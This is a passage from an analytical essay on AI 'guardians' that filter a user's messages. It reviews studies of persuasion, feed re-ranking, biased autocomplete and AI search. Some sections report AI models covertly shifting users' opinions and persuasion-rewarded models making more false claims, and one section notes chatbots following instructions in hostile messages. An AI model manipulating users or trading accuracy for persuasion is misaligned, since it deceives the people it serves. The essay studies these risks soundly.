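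Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Their measure of discernment is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one, and it runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a greater tendency to call everything fake.

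In one experiment with 96 players of *Bad News*, discernment went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while bias toward answering "fake" rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another, with 58 players, discernment stayed at 0.88 and bias rose from −0.16 to 0.14. The largest dataset, with 13,564 players, showed a small improvement in discernment, from 0.88 to 0.91, but those players had rated only two true items and three fake ones. The researchers had also written the fake items themselves, so players may have picked up on differences that had little to do with truth. One group of *Go Viral!* players improved from 0.86 to 0.89, but a control group that hadn't played improved from 0.84 to 0.86. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly made people answer "fake" more often.

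Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria reached much the same conclusion with new data. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), 353 undergraduates rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing *Bad News* or *Tetris*. The study they were replicating had used only three true tweets. Among students who played *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51, with no measurable change in their ability to tell the two apart.

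The other side has a substantial reply. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which drew on far fewer studies. Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers behind the reply, also helped to create *Bad News*. That is a reason for independent teams to repeat the analysis, but the size of its dataset still counts in its favour.

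I would give the pooled result more weight on whether inoculation can improve discernment, but still take the earlier results seriously on how easily it can fail to. An average over 33 experiments could include some versions of a game that sharpen judgment and others that mainly spread distrust. The difference may depend partly on whether players find out how accurate their judgments are. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that discernment improves when players also get exercises with feedback on their answers. Someone who learns only about tricks has a reason to be suspicious whenever she thinks she sees one, but if she also learns when her suspicion was wrong, she can correct herself.

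The wardens' participants got no such feedback during the experiment. A guardian could offer it more easily than a game can, at least when the truth later becomes known. In December, for example, it could tell the woman that the fund it warned her about in March was legitimate.

### Messages without a warning

A guardian's warnings can also make its user too trusting, because she may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a message is true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These participants rated the labelled headlines somewhat less accurate than a control group did, but they rated the unlabelled ones more accurate, including the other six false headlines.

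The woman is right to be less suspicious of messages without a warning than she would be if she had no guardian. Suppose 20 of every 100 messages are hostile, and the guardian checks a random half of all messages and never makes an error. It puts warnings on 10 hostile messages. Of the 90 messages without a warning, 10 are hostile, or about 11%, compared with 20% if there were no guardian. Pennycook and colleagues prove a general version of this with a model of a person who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Whatever that person thinks about how often the checkers check and how often they err, a warning lowers her belief in a headline and the absence of one raises it. The woman's reasoning goes wrong if she assumes that the guardian has checked everything, because she then expects none of the 90 messages to be hostile when 10 of them are.

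In signal detection terms, people lower their threshold for believing claims that have no label. The general warnings that Hoes and colleagues studied raised that threshold for true and false claims alike. A guardian could plausibly have both effects on the same person, making her wary of financial advice in general but careless about any particular piece that comes without a warning. The wardens in the experiment also stayed silent when they saw no threat. If participants took that silence for approval, it may have helped some of the hostile persuaders who still succeeded.

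As a remedy, Pennycook and colleagues tested labelling true items as well. In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. When only some false headlines had labels, reading "FALSE", people became more willing to share the unlabelled ones. When some true headlines were also labelled "TRUE", that effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Far fewer participants then thought somebody had verified the unlabelled headlines.

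The woman's guardian could do the same. If it marks the 40 honest messages it has checked, 50 messages remain with no mark of any kind. Ten of those are hostile, which is the same 20% she would have assumed without a guardian, so the absence of a label no longer misleads her.

But this works so neatly only because the guardian never makes an error. If it misses 2 of the 10 hostile messages it checks, it will mark 42 messages as sound, and 2 of those will be hostile. A woman who understands this will put the risk of a marked message at about 5%. She will then be about a quarter as suspicious of the two hostile messages it missed as she would have been without a guardian.

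## Would a guardian steer its user's beliefs?

Even a guardian that never mistook an honest message for a hostile one would influence what the retired woman thinks. It has to order her messages, word its notes and decide how hard to argue when it disagrees with something she has read. These choices can shift her opinions even if the guardian's maker doesn't intend it, and an owner with an agenda could use them to do so deliberately. Researchers have run large experiments on ordering, wording and arguing, but none tested a guardian.

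### Putting messages in order

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a browser extension that works much like a re-ranking guardian. When a participant opened their feed on X (formerly Twitter), the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight counted as polarising.

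The researchers recruited the 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, in the summer before the 2024 election. For the first three days, the extension left their feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feeds of one group and added polarising posts from other participants' feeds to those of another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

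Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Each true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimate. Participants who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while browsing, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

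About 74% of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience of X. That figure includes the control groups, who had no change to notice. But even the participants who did report a change guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

Each added post may also have had more effect than each hidden one. Before the intervention, participants viewed about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them polarising. Hiding cut that exposure by 91% and adding raised it by 23%, so one group saw about 15 fewer polarising posts a day and the other about 4 more. Yet the two groups' feelings changed by similar amounts. The comparison is rough, partly because the added posts matched the reader's own politics. If it holds up, a log of everything a guardian has removed would miss much of its influence, because it wouldn't include what the guardian had moved to the top.

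Most people would probably be glad to dislike their opponents a little less, but the researchers chose that direction, and reversing one instruction made people dislike their opponents more. The retired woman's guardian could make her more nervous about investing just by placing accurate stories about market crashes near the top of her news. Whether a week of that would change her mind about a fund is unknown, because Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about people.

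### Supplying the words

A guardian that drafts replies or suggests phrases has a more intimate influence on its user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant configured to argue one side. Those participants' posts and their answers to a later survey both leaned towards the assistant's side.

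Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring standardised tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group had no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

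People who wrote with the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's view.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an AI assistant shift from recalling ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the ones it presents. Someone who rejects every suggestion has still spent time thinking about the assistant's points and may never consider her own. Williams-Ceci mentions other possibilities, such as people inferring their opinions from what they have just written, and says the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them.

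The second experiment tested whether warnings help. Its 1,097 participants, who had given their opinions weeks earlier, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that the suggestions would be biased, and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. Most people who saw biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

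This seems to conflict with the warden experiment, in which warnings changed a great many decisions. But the wardens commented on particular messages as they arrived, while these participants got a general notice about a tool that was helping them write. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning works only if it appears alongside the biased suggestion. If so, a notice on the guardian's set-up screen that it leans towards caution would do little to help the woman.

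She would be most exposed to the guardian's influence when she asks it to help her write to her son about her savings and it suggests "I'd rather not take risks at my age". She might come to believe this even if she deletes it. A note beside the chatbot's message is more like the list of arguments, which shifted people's views less. Lazar's attention guardians would face a similar problem because they would learn what users value by talking with them. If the guardian helps her put her values into words, some of the values it then serves may be its own suggestions.

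The failed debriefing also complicates a natural test of whether influence is acceptable, *reflective endorsement*, which asks whether a person would approve of the influence after learning how it worked and thinking it over. The debriefed participants kept their new opinions after learning about the bias, but it would be odd to count that as approval, because they may have been judging the influence with opinions it had already changed.

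### Arguing back

When the guardian writes a rebuttal, the woman can at least see that it is trying to change her mind. The danger here comes from how its developer trains it to argue.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of chatbot persuasion considered here. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position. The researchers compared participants' agreement with that position, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group who had no such conversation. They then used another language model to check 466,769 of the persuaders' factual claims, and had professional fact-checkers rate a subset to validate its judgments.

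Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to use moral reframing, or recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Fitting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

But the models became less accurate as they packed in more claims. With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective model, instructions and training:

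| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (multiplying the two rows above) | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

One of the training methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tested bears directly on guardians. They trained a "reward model" on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Among the open-source models that the researchers had prepared for conversation themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The researchers hadn't asked for less accuracy, but the reward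 model scored replies only on the predicted change in opinion, regardless of whether they were accurate.

Suppose a company trains the woman's guardian in the same way, rewarding it whenever a user drops a plan that a hostile persuader has suggested. The guardian would probably learn to make more claims, and more of them would be false, even if the company's goal was to protect users and everyone there valued honesty. The measured loss of accuracy was small, but choosing the best of a dozen drafts is a fairly weak form of training, and a stronger form might reduce accuracy more.

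This particular problem looks fixable, because the models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training the models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points without measurably changing how persuasive they were. A developer could therefore penalise false claims without making a model much less persuasive.

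Accuracy isn't enough, because a guardian that makes only true claims can still choose the ones that favour its side, just as the chatbot chose the best of five genuine reports. It might tell the woman about every year in which the fund fell. A better reward would depend on whether she makes the right decision. Training would also include conversations with benign advisers, where talking her out of a sound plan counts as a failure, because training only on hostile conversations would reward suspicion.

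There is also little reason to make a guardian as persuasive as possible. In the warden experiment, a model weaker than the persuader cut the persuader's success by more than half. The woman also has to be able to check what the guardian tells her. Two claims that she could look up would help her judgment more than 22 claims in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. At that rate, she would hear a new claim about every 25 seconds.

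### Discrediting a source in advance

A guardian's most natural warning to its user is perhaps "This chatbot is trying to manipulate you," but cult leaders and propagandists say much the same about their critics.

The philosopher Endre Begby calls the underlying move *evidential preemption*. A speaker asserts something and adds that other people will deny it, so that their denials carry less weight. Butzer's critical reply, *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024), quotes Begby's formula, "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Simon Fraser University, Begby's university, describes the topic as undercutting opposing views without offering further argument, evidence or proof.

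Warning someone about opposing arguments in advance works because of how people normally trust a speaker. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, starts from the principle that a hearer who is justified in believing something on a speaker's word is also justified in assuming that the speaker has considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. If she then meets an opposing argument that the speaker predicted, she can reasonably suppose that the speaker has already taken it into account. So the warning can change how she *ought* to respond to later evidence, even if she reasons correctly.

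The savings example shows how this could happen. Suppose again that the fund has a 30% chance of being good and that honest advice is right 80% of the time, so an honest recommendation raises the woman's estimate to 63%. Now the guardian tells her that the chatbot will recommend any fund, good or bad. If she fully believes this, she learns nothing from the recommendation and her estimate stays at 30%. If she gives the warning a 50% chance of being true, the recommendation raises her estimate only to 39%.

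The recommendation also makes the warning more credible, because the guardian predicted it. An honest adviser would recommend only 38% of funds overall, so her confidence in the warning should rise from 50% to about 72%. If the chatbot then recommended another fund with the same odds, her confidence in that fund would rise only from 30% to 34%. An honest chatbot could therefore lose her trust by giving honest recommendations.

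C. Thi Nguyen describes this pattern in "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles". In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear other voices. In an *echo chamber*, they may hear them but have learned to distrust them, so each disagreement confirms what they were told about outsiders. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

In the example, she would know that the warning was false if the chatbot even once advised her against a fund. But a guardian that removes messages from sources it distrusts would hide that advice from her. Discrediting a source and also screening it is therefore more dangerous than doing either alone.

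A guardian can avoid most of this by giving reasons she can check. "The bank earns a commission on this fund, and here is the fee schedule" gives her evidence as well as a verdict. It also limits how much she should discount what the chatbot says, because a commission is a reason to doubt its enthusiasm but not the accuracy of the fund's price history.

A warning is also more useful if it could turn out to be wrong. "It will recommend the fund" is a poor prediction because honest advisers often recommend funds too, and it tests nothing if the guardian has already read the recommendation. "Ask it what the bank earns, and it will change the subject" is much better. Suppose hostile chatbots would dodge the question 80% of the time and honest ones 10%. If the woman starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is hostile, a dodge should raise that to 89%, and a straight answer should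 lower it to 18%.

Warnings about tactics have an advantage over warnings about sources, such as "Don't trust your bank," because a user can apply a warning about tactics to anyone, including the guardian. If the guardian tells her to be careful when someone hurries her, she can still weigh the other things a chatbot tells her, and she can notice if the guardian starts hurrying her.

But honest people use many of the same tactics as hostile ones. Some offers have real deadlines, and one warden mistook a benign adviser's doubts for manipulation. Warning people about tactics can make them suspicious of every source, which was the complaint against the misinformation games.

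Some sources also deserve to be discredited. If a message comes from a fraudster impersonating the bank, the woman gains nothing by weighing each of its arguments. The guardian can warn her about the source and give a reason she can check, such as that the sender's address isn't the bank's. Whether she can check the reason therefore distinguishes a guardian's warning from a propagandist's better than whether the warning is about tactics or sources. This test is imperfect too, since a guardian might have good evidence that it can't show her, such as a confidential fraud report. She then has to decide how far its record justifies taking its word.

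### Nudging at scale

So far the worry has been about one guardian and one user. The philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, worries about AI systems steering almost everyone in almost everything. He focuses on nudging in the tradition of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*. A familiar example is a company pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out. Koralus accepts that such nudges may be justified case by case, but he argues that at the scale AI makes possible, nudging threatens to become "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

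One of Koralus's reasons is that personalized nudges make accountability harder. Everyone who buys a sugary drink sees the same warning label, so people can discuss it and campaign against it. If an AI nudges each person differently, nobody sees the nudges that others receive. At most, people might all see a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Few of the participants on X could have said what had happened to their feeds, which suggests that he is right to worry.

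He also argues that societies learn by letting many people try different things. Prices and scientific knowledge both emerge from many separate decisions, without a central planner. An AI system that frames people's choices relies on some model of how the world works, and people who always choose through it get fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong. His example, which also fits the retired woman, is default pension plans, which tend to use index funds, cheap funds that hold a whole market. That may be sensible for most savers today, but some economists worry that so much money in such funds could make markets less stable. If every guardian steered its user towards the same cautious option, every user would share any mistake about that option. Science News reports a similar concern about writing assistants, that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population.

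Koralus adds that people discover what they value partly by making decisions, so an AI that frames enough of their decisions can change the standards by which they would judge it and decide whether to keep using it. The more widely systems share the same criteria, the more there is to gain from gaming them. Businesses already sell services that help clients appear in ChatGPT's answers. A persuader who learned what one popular guardian lets through could reach all of its users.

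"Totalitarianism" seems too strong for a tool that the woman chose and can switch off. Koralus aims the charge mainly at centrally controlled systems, and he distinguishes an agent that a health agency runs from one that a person hires. But he notes that models trained on the same data can share weaknesses without anyone coordinating them. If millions of people kept the default settings on guardians that ran on two or three companies' models, much of his argument would apply to those guardians. His own remedy is AI that helps people inquire by asking them questions.

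Defenders of nudging reply that steering is unavoidable. Sunstein holds that people always choose within some arrangement of options, so objecting to such arrangements in general is pointless. Koralus answers that an arrangement nobody designed is different from one built to produce a result. Many old cities grew up without a plan, and calling their street layouts "urban planning" would blur the distinction. He adds that people make many choices in much the same way however the options are framed.

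His answer works less well for social media, where somebody did design the arrangement. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, describe how the large platforms gather candidate posts and rank them largely by how likely the user is to click, like or linger. This ranking reflects what people do on impulse, which often differs from what they would choose with better information and more self-control. Showing the newest posts first avoids some of these problems, but users must then sort posts themselves, and a relevant post from this morning appears below trivial ones from this afternoon. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, call recommender systems necessary for effective agency online, because there is too much information to manage without them.

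If that is right, a person who switches off her guardian's re-ranking of a social feed goes back to the platform's ranking, which serves the platform and isn't neutral. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to a guardian merely because it steers. The reply is much weaker for the woman's private mail, where letters from her pension provider and her son would otherwise arrive in the order they were sent. Even on a feed, it doesn't show that all rankings are equally good. The two altered feeds in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment both replaced X's own ranking, and they pushed people in opposite directions.

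The philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, whereas critics and defenders of nudging often both assume that nudges bypass reasoning. An employee who stays in the default pension scheme may be treating the default as a recommendation from someone who has thought about pensions, and recommendations are evidence. On this view, a guardian that puts the pension provider's letter first is telling the woman that the letter matters.

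A recommendation is good evidence only if the guardian making it is well informed and on the user's side, and she can't judge either if she doesn't know that the guardian has recommended anything. If it moves a letter to the top of her mail without telling her, she might assume the letter is there because it arrived last. A short label saying that the guardian moved it up because a reply is due on Friday would let her open the letter and check the date.

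## Would a guardian narrow what its user encounters?

A guardian could also limit the retired woman's thinking without pushing her towards any particular conclusion. If it learns what she usually reads and screens out the rest, she may meet fewer views that oppose her own. She may also miss things she would never have searched for but would have been glad to find. If millions of people rely on the same guardian, they may all miss the same things and so be unable to tell each other about them.

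One of these losses can happen without the others. A guardian could show its user a column she disagrees with every morning and still never surprise her. Everyone in a country could read widely and still miss the same thing.

### A guardian that imitates its user

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes an AI system that imitates one person. (Forethought's tool of the same name watches for its user's lapses rather than imitating the user.) Gwern's system would learn from the person's emails, chat logs and other writing until it could predict what they would say and choose. It would then do much of their work and screen all their messages.

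Gwern came to the idea partly through his great-aunt, who got so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself to deal with them. Her daughter now screens everything. He expects to be in a similar position within a few years, as AI systems get better at deceiving people.

Gwern argues that an imitation of the woman would be more trustworthy than an ordinary chatbot. Ordinary chatbots serve their owners, who profit from advertising and subscriptions, and they will take instructions from almost any text they are given, including a hostile message. An imitation should be harder to hijack, because it would treat a message as she would, as something a stranger had written. She would correct its mistakes, and each correction would permanently change the model. When it couldn't tell what she wanted, it would ask. If it captures her personality and values, he writes, "you can trust it as much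 as you trust yourself".

But the people who most need a guardian don't trust themselves. A faithful imitation of the great-aunt might fall for the same calls she does. Gwern wants the imitation to do what its user would do, only better, so something has to determine which of the habits in the record of her behaviour are values to keep and which are weaknesses to correct. The daughter was presumably a good screener partly because she differed from her mother.

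Readers of the essay also objected that people's desires conflict and change. A guardian for someone addicted to sports betting could find her better odds or help her stop, and she wants both. Someone losing their religious faith may want help keeping it one year and help leaving the next, and a guardian trained on a decade of their devout emails will probably serve the earlier desire. One reader who had tried to train models to match their own behaviour found the results always heavily biased, and saw no way to separate matching a user's desires from telling the user what they want to hear.

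Gwern partly answers this question. His guardian would keep learning from its user. Two of his core principles are that it should help her develop her ideals and not settle for "mediocrity and stasis", and that it must not manipulate or guide her in any way that doesn't derive from her.

It would be hard to tell whether a guardian was following those principles. *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a draft reply to Gwern, suggests replaying a recorded session in which a user browsed ten tweets and checking whether the model predicts what she did. This is a sensible test of how well the model captures her present tastes, but a guardian also chooses what she reads, so its score would rise if years of filtered reading made her more predictable.

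### An argument that would change her mind

Suppose the woman has refused to invest for forty years, and a well-meaning adviser sends her a sound argument for investing in a cheap, broad fund. If her guardian lets through only messages she already agrees with, it will block this one, along with every other good argument for changing her mind. If it lets through any message she would agree with after reading it, it will admit the adviser's argument, but also any manipulation skilful enough to persuade her.

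Both rules fail because they filter arguments by the conclusions she would reach. It would be better to filter them by how they persuade, such as whether they rely on false claims, hide who is paying or hurry her. Honest arguments could then persuade her of anything. But the guardian would have to recognise dishonesty, and it won't learn to do that by imitating her unless she is already good at it herself.

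Gwern would probably say that the guardian should ask. That works well here, since she learns from the question "Do you want to read a case for investing?" that there is one. But he also wants the questions to dwindle to a few hard ones a day, and the guardian would ask only when it was unsure of her answer. After forty years of refusals, it would be very sure. It would therefore consult her least about her most settled opinions, which she is least likely to reconsider without help.

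A guardian could correct for this by showing her an argument she hasn't met before, even when it confidently predicts she will reject it. Gwern notes that such a model needn't imitate only its user. It could also predict how a bolder saver of her age would judge the message, and show it to her if the two predictions differed. Forethought's coaching tool, which would challenge its user where that might help, is less likely to have this problem.

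### Do people who ask an AI hear fewer opposing views?

Nobody has tested an imitating guardian on this question, but researchers have studied AI search, which also stands between people and what they read. Sharma, Liao and Xiao's *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) reports an early experiment in which 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as whether to forgive student debt, and wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot running on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. Every system drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic.

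The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with conventional search and 15 to 16 with the chatbots. Since people made only three or four queries each, the chatbot figure amounts to about half a query per person. The links to sources did not change the result.

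Participants' stated attitudes hardly changed, and their essays were equally one-sided whichever system they had used. But when they then read one new article on each side, chatbot users agreed with the one supporting their view about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one, on a five-point scale. The gap for search-engine users was 0.8 points.

People using conventional search were selective too. They asked balanced questions but opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on those that didn't. Both splits are roughly 60 to 40, so some of the selectivity may have moved from choosing links to choosing questions.

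A second experiment bears more directly on the worry about flattery. Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view, and compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots.

| | Chatbot agrees with the user | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's view, minus queries against it | 43 points | 16 points | 12 points |
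| Essay sentences for the user's view, minus sentences against it | 52 points | 35 points | 16 points |

People with the agreeable chatbot asked far more one-sided questions, but they didn't rate it as noticeably more biased than people rated the neutral one. People did notice when a chatbot was biased against their views. A guardian that had absorbed the woman's opinions might therefore narrow her reading without seeming slanted to her. The disagreeing chatbot made essays more balanced, though this effect was only marginally significant, and it barely changed what people asked. Supplying opposing arguments may get them into people's essays without leading people to look for more.

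*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, found broadening rather than narrowing. It reports a 38-day field experiment in late 2024 with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website. Some readers saw the usual list of articles, while others saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

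Readers with AI answers covered more topics. The researchers' measure of spread, the number of topics a reader would cover if they divided their reading evenly, rose from 4.6 to 5.6. The ten most popular topics made up 37% of what these readers consumed, compared with 41% for the other group.

However, Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles that people opened, they found no clear change in how widely individuals read. They also measured topics, not viewpoints, and an answer about student debt might cite five articles but present only one side of the dispute. The result is good evidence that summaries needn't confine people to a few subjects, but we can infer little from it about whether people encounter opposing views.

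In the same experiment, summaries reduced the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result by 21 percentage points and raised the share that led to a click on a cited article by 14. People opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles in total. All of those articles were on the newspaper's own site, and outside services may work differently. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Moran, Rosala and Brown as finding that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, discourage people from visiting the pages themselves. For the woman, it probably matters whether her guardian's summaries link to the originals and leave her curious enough to open them.

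### Finding things she wasn't looking for

A user who suspects that she is missing opposing views can ask her guardian for them, but she can't ask for a discovery because she doesn't know what it would be.

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, show how this can go wrong. They had residents of New York and New Jersey search several thousand real events in New York City and choose one, with a chance to win tickets to it. Some used menus and a search box, some used a chatbot, and some used the menus with an AI-powered search box. Participants then reported how much they valued their chosen event through a bidding procedure that rewards honest answers.

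The chatbot came last, although the researchers had predicted that it would beat the menus because people can ask it for "something romantic for date night". People who had menus as well as AI valued their event about 22% more than people who had only the chatbot. The chatbot-only group also spent 26% longer in a session than the others. Newer models did no better than an old one. The chatbot did as well as the menus for people who wanted a particular artist, venue or team, so most of the loss was among people who were exploring.

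Allu and Kagan attribute the problem to the lack of a menu. Without one, chatbot users had to guess what the catalogue contained, so they asked for events that weren't in it or searched too narrowly. Typing and waiting also seem to have tired them, and they often took one of the first suggestions.

Mittal and colleagues saw something similar when people spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning using either ChatGPT or Google (with its AI summaries turned off). They think ChatGPT's conversational style and personalised answers may have led people to ask narrower questions and explore less of the subject. ChatGPT also tended to supply finished products rather than general principles, which may have given people less reason to explore further.

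Browsing declined in the Washington Post experiment too. After a search, readers with AI answers were 5 percentage points less likely to browse elsewhere on the site, where they might have come across a story they hadn't searched for.

A guardian that only answers questions would share the chatbot's weakness, but a guardian could also summarize what it held back. A line such as "Held back this week: 31 newsletters, 6 charity appeals, 4 articles about investing, 2 local concerts" would show the woman what she could ask for. She could read it in a few seconds, and she might decide to go to one of the concerts.

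Gwern suggests that a guardian could use its idle time to combine random items from its user's records and pass on any interesting connections. This might well produce ideas, but mostly from material she had already collected. To bring her anything new, the guardian would have to let in some items that it expected her to find dull. If it was wrong about 2% of them, showing her one a day at random would give her about 7 interesting items a year and 358 dull ones. That may be worthwhile for headlines but not for hour-long lectures. The guardian should choose only from items it considers dull, and exclude any it suspects of being hostile.

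### When everyone has the same filter

One person's blind spot does limited harm if her friends don't share it. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many people or organisations rely on the same algorithm and therefore make the same mistakes. In a 2021 paper, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers ranking the same job applicants can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate judgments it replaced.

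Their result depends partly on competition, since two employers can't hire the same person. It doesn't carry over directly to guardians, because two people can read the same message. But with guardians too, shared mistakes add up differently from separate ones.

Suppose someone sends an honest message to ten people, and each person's guardian has a 5% chance of wrongly removing it. On average, half a person misses the message, however the guardians' errors are related. But the other figures vary enormously:

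| The ten guardians | Chance that at least one person misses it | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Make independent errors | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Share half of their errors | 25% | 2.5% |
| Run on two independent models, five people each | 10% | 0.25% |
| Are all the same guardian | 5% | 5% |

With independent guardians, someone quite often misses the message, but nine others can tell her about it. If everyone shares a single guardian, the whole group misses one message in twenty, and nobody has reason to suspect it. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference, because each guardian is right 95% of the time in every row.

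The second row is perhaps the most realistic. Even with ten brands of guardian, one message in 40 reaches nobody if half of their errors come from something they share, such as training data. With just two models whose errors were unrelated, the figure would be one in 400.

A common filter has some merit because it gives people shared topics to discuss, and they can hardly debate a pension reform that half of them have never heard of. In the Washington Post experiment, readers with AI answers consumed 69% more information on the most widely read topics, even though their reading was also more varied. The danger is that a common filter would leave out the same things for everyone, and a study that counts what people saw can't detect that.

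*Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five AI search systems, found that they expose people to different sources, so someone who used two of them would see more than someone who used one. But the audit covers only one time and place, and it didn't test whether users would notice what their system left out.

### Honest people who sound like fraudsters

Some people who write to the woman are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a consumer campaigner discovers that the woman's pension provider has been overcharging its customers, and writes to urge them to distrust the provider's explanations and move their money before the next fee is due. The campaigner's claims are true, but a stranger is telling a pensioner to distrust her provider and move her money quickly, as a fraudster would.

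An average error rate can hide this. Suppose 95% of honest messages are conventional and 5% are unusual. A guardian that wrongly removes 2% of the conventional ones and 62% of the unusual ones still has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Its maker could truthfully advertise that figure while the campaigner failed to reach most of the people she wrote to. Writing again would not help much, because the same features would trigger the filter each time. If the customers all had the same guardian, she might reach none of them.

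The customers also lose. They learn little new from a letter in which the provider says that all is well, whereas the campaigner's letter could save them money. Messages that depart from what most people believe are often wrong, but the correct ones are more useful to the reader. A guardian that treats every wrongful removal as equally harmful will therefore remove too many unconventional messages.

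Studies of AI search hint at which sources get left out, though they don't measure the effect on unorthodox speakers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot on 11,500 queries. The AI systems favoured popular websites and those of governments and educational institutions less than ordinary search did, which could help less established voices. But the AI systems were more likely to retrieve content that Google owns. Websites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI products, also appeared less often in AI Overviews, even though Google had access to their content. So a source can lose readers for reasons unrelated to its honesty or accuracy.

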